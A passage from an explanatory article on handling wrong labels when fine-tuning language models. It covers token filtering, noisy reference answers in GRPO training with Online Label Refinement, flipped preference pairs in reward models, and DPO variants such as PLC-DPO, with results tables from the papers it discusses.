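| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.12 | 53.64 | 55.20 | 55.00 |

The gains over training on all tokens are between 0.9 and 3.1 points, and dropping a random 40% of the tokens lowered the score by less than half a point. On the 3B model, two of the seven tests (TruthfulQA and TydiQA) account for two-thirds of the self-evolving version's gain, and its MMLU score fell slightly. Pang and colleagues describe this pattern, another form of confirmation bias, as the rich getting richer, with the reference model selecting tokens well where it is already improving and badly elsewhere.

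A better reference model didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 11 points higher on MMLU than the usual reference, but the 3B model scored 56.96 on MMLU with the 8B model as its reference and 57.09 with the usual one.

These results don't establish that the method removes wrong answers. The 50,000 training examples had already passed a quality filter based on language models' ratings, and the experiments didn't deliberately add errors. A random slip would probably get a low score, because nothing else in the data raises the probability the reference model assigns to it. But if many of the shop's replies mention 60 days, the reference model learns to assign "60" a high probability, so the token scores highly and the mistake stays. Later papers such as *ssToken* (2025) and *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* also filter individual tokens.

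### Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models learn by trial and error. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the common algorithm GRPO, each solution's weight in the update, called its advantage, is

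(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the reference answer is wrongly 15. If none of the model's eight solutions ends in 15, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If two solutions end in 15, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training then reinforces the wrong answer and discourages any solution that reached 12.

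*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of wrong answer inactive and the second active. Classification has no equivalent of an inactive error, because a wrong label there always contributes to the loss.

They also found something like the memorisation effect. With half of the reference answers wrong, the model's most common answer became correct at about the same pace on mislabelled and correctly labelled problems early in training, but progress on the mislabelled ones later fell behind. Their method, Online Label Refinement, takes advantage of the early period. After about five epochs, it replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if the share of solutions giving the most common answer is rising from epoch to epoch (a fitted slope above 0.05) and that answer matches the one that has most often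 been in the majority so far.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 mathematics problems. They created inactive noise by replacing reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, and active noise by using wrong answers the model had just produced. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests. The model scored 24.8% before this training.

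| Wrong reference answers | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in every row, by 3.6 points on average for inactive noise and 3.9 for active noise. The size of the gain is uncertain. The method scored higher with 50% active noise than with 30%, which suggests that differences of three points can arise by chance. On a larger set of 4,000 problems with half the answers wrong, the gains were 5.6 points for inactive noise and 3.6 for active noise.

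With 50% active noise, small-loss selection reached 18.1%, which was lower than the untrained model and lower than the 34.8% reached by selecting problems at random. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all the solutions succeeded or all failed, so the problem offers nothing to learn from. A small loss is therefore a weak sign of whether the reference answer is right.

TTRL, which ignores the reference answers and rewards solutions for matching the majority answer, was competitive with refinement. It scored 36.9% on the mathematics tests, between plain GRPO and refinement with 50% active noise. On three tests from other fields, it averaged 57.7%, compared with 53.9% for refinement.

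In the run with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the majority answers that the method selected were correct. Its theory assumes that the model initially finds the true answer more likely than the wrong one. On a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake, the majority answer would be wrong. The method also needs answers a program can compare, such as numbers, so it wouldn't work on the shop's replies without a judge.

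### Preference pairs and votes among reward models

Developers often train a reward model on preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The model gives each response a score r, and the probability that the chosen response is better is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The responses are free text, but the label again has only two values, so a practitioner can correct a wrong label by flipping it.

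Preference labels are very noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its HH-RLHF data. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on this data, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result across the ten models to get the preference strength. This was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected response even though they were trained on the opposite label.

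In one of them, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The strength is −5.86.

To check the vote, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest. Flipping the labels in the lowest group would therefore raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%, but flipping those in the middle group would not help. Agreement in the middle group is close to chance, probably because the two responses in each pair are about equally good.

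Training a separate model on each tenth of the data showed the same pattern. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths made the data useful. The next two tenths produced models that were right about half the time.

The labels of doubtful pairs can be softened instead of flipped. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the chosen response with 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen response a 90% probability of being preferred, so training doesn't keep pushing the two scores apart. Wang and colleagues also subtract a margin, so that pairs with a strong preference need a larger difference in score. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so presumably it belongs inside the sigmoid σ.

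They compared ordinary training with flipping or softening the labels of pairs with negative strength, each combined with the margin. Ordinary training did better on the original validation labels, as expected if it had learned the annotators' mistakes. On GPT-4's labels, its accuracy fluctuated a lot, while the models trained on flipped or softened pairs were steadier and better overall. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, language models trained against these reward models improved clearly on harmful prompts and less on ordinary requests.

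A low preference strength doesn't prove that a label is wrong. An annotator may have preferred a short reply for good reasons that most others don't share, and flipping the label would record that annotator as agreeing with the majority.

### Correcting preferences during training

Most recent work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO trains the language model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The margin m is the size of this increase for a given pair, and the loss is −log σ(m).

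*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses this margin to split pairs into clean, flipped and tied during training. It standardises m by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high standardised margin z counts as evidence for a clean label, a low one for a flipped label and a value near zero for a tie. With equal starting weights and all other settings at 1, a pair with z = −1 gets a weight of 79% for flipped and about 11% each for clean and tied. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the responses swapped, and a term that discourages large margins. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and the loss for uncertain pairs stays close to it throughout.

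Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average, and the next best method won 55.5%. It lost to ordinary DPO in some combinations, including one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it won 42.5% of comparisons.

Standardising the margin tends to make some clean pairs look flipped, because some pairs will always be below average, even in a dataset without mistakes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results that seem to show this effect in simulations where 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong and all the errors were in clear-cut comparisons. PLC-DPO found nearly every flipped pair, but only 30% to 37% of the pairs it flagged were really flipped, and it flagged 14% to 18% of the clean ones. At a noise rate of 10%, reversing every flagged pair would leave 13% to 16% of the labels wrong,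 up from 10%. PLC-DPO uses partial weights instead, which should do less damage.

Other methods only reduce the influence of suspicious pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) does this for pairs with an unusually large gap and reports better robustness both to random flips and to flips that favour shorter responses. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is right. For one pair in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, it estimated 3.7%. The prompt asked for a single category number, and the chosen response begins with the right number, 13, but then adds a long run of unrelated and partly false text. A checker that tested only for the right answer would have accepted this response.

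*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a preference label being flipped depends on the content of the pair, as with instance-dependent noise in classification. Such errors are the hardest to correct. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, annotators were biased by a feature unrelated to the true preference. When that feature had a skewed distribution and 40% of the labels were wrong, none of the methods tested recovered the true preference.
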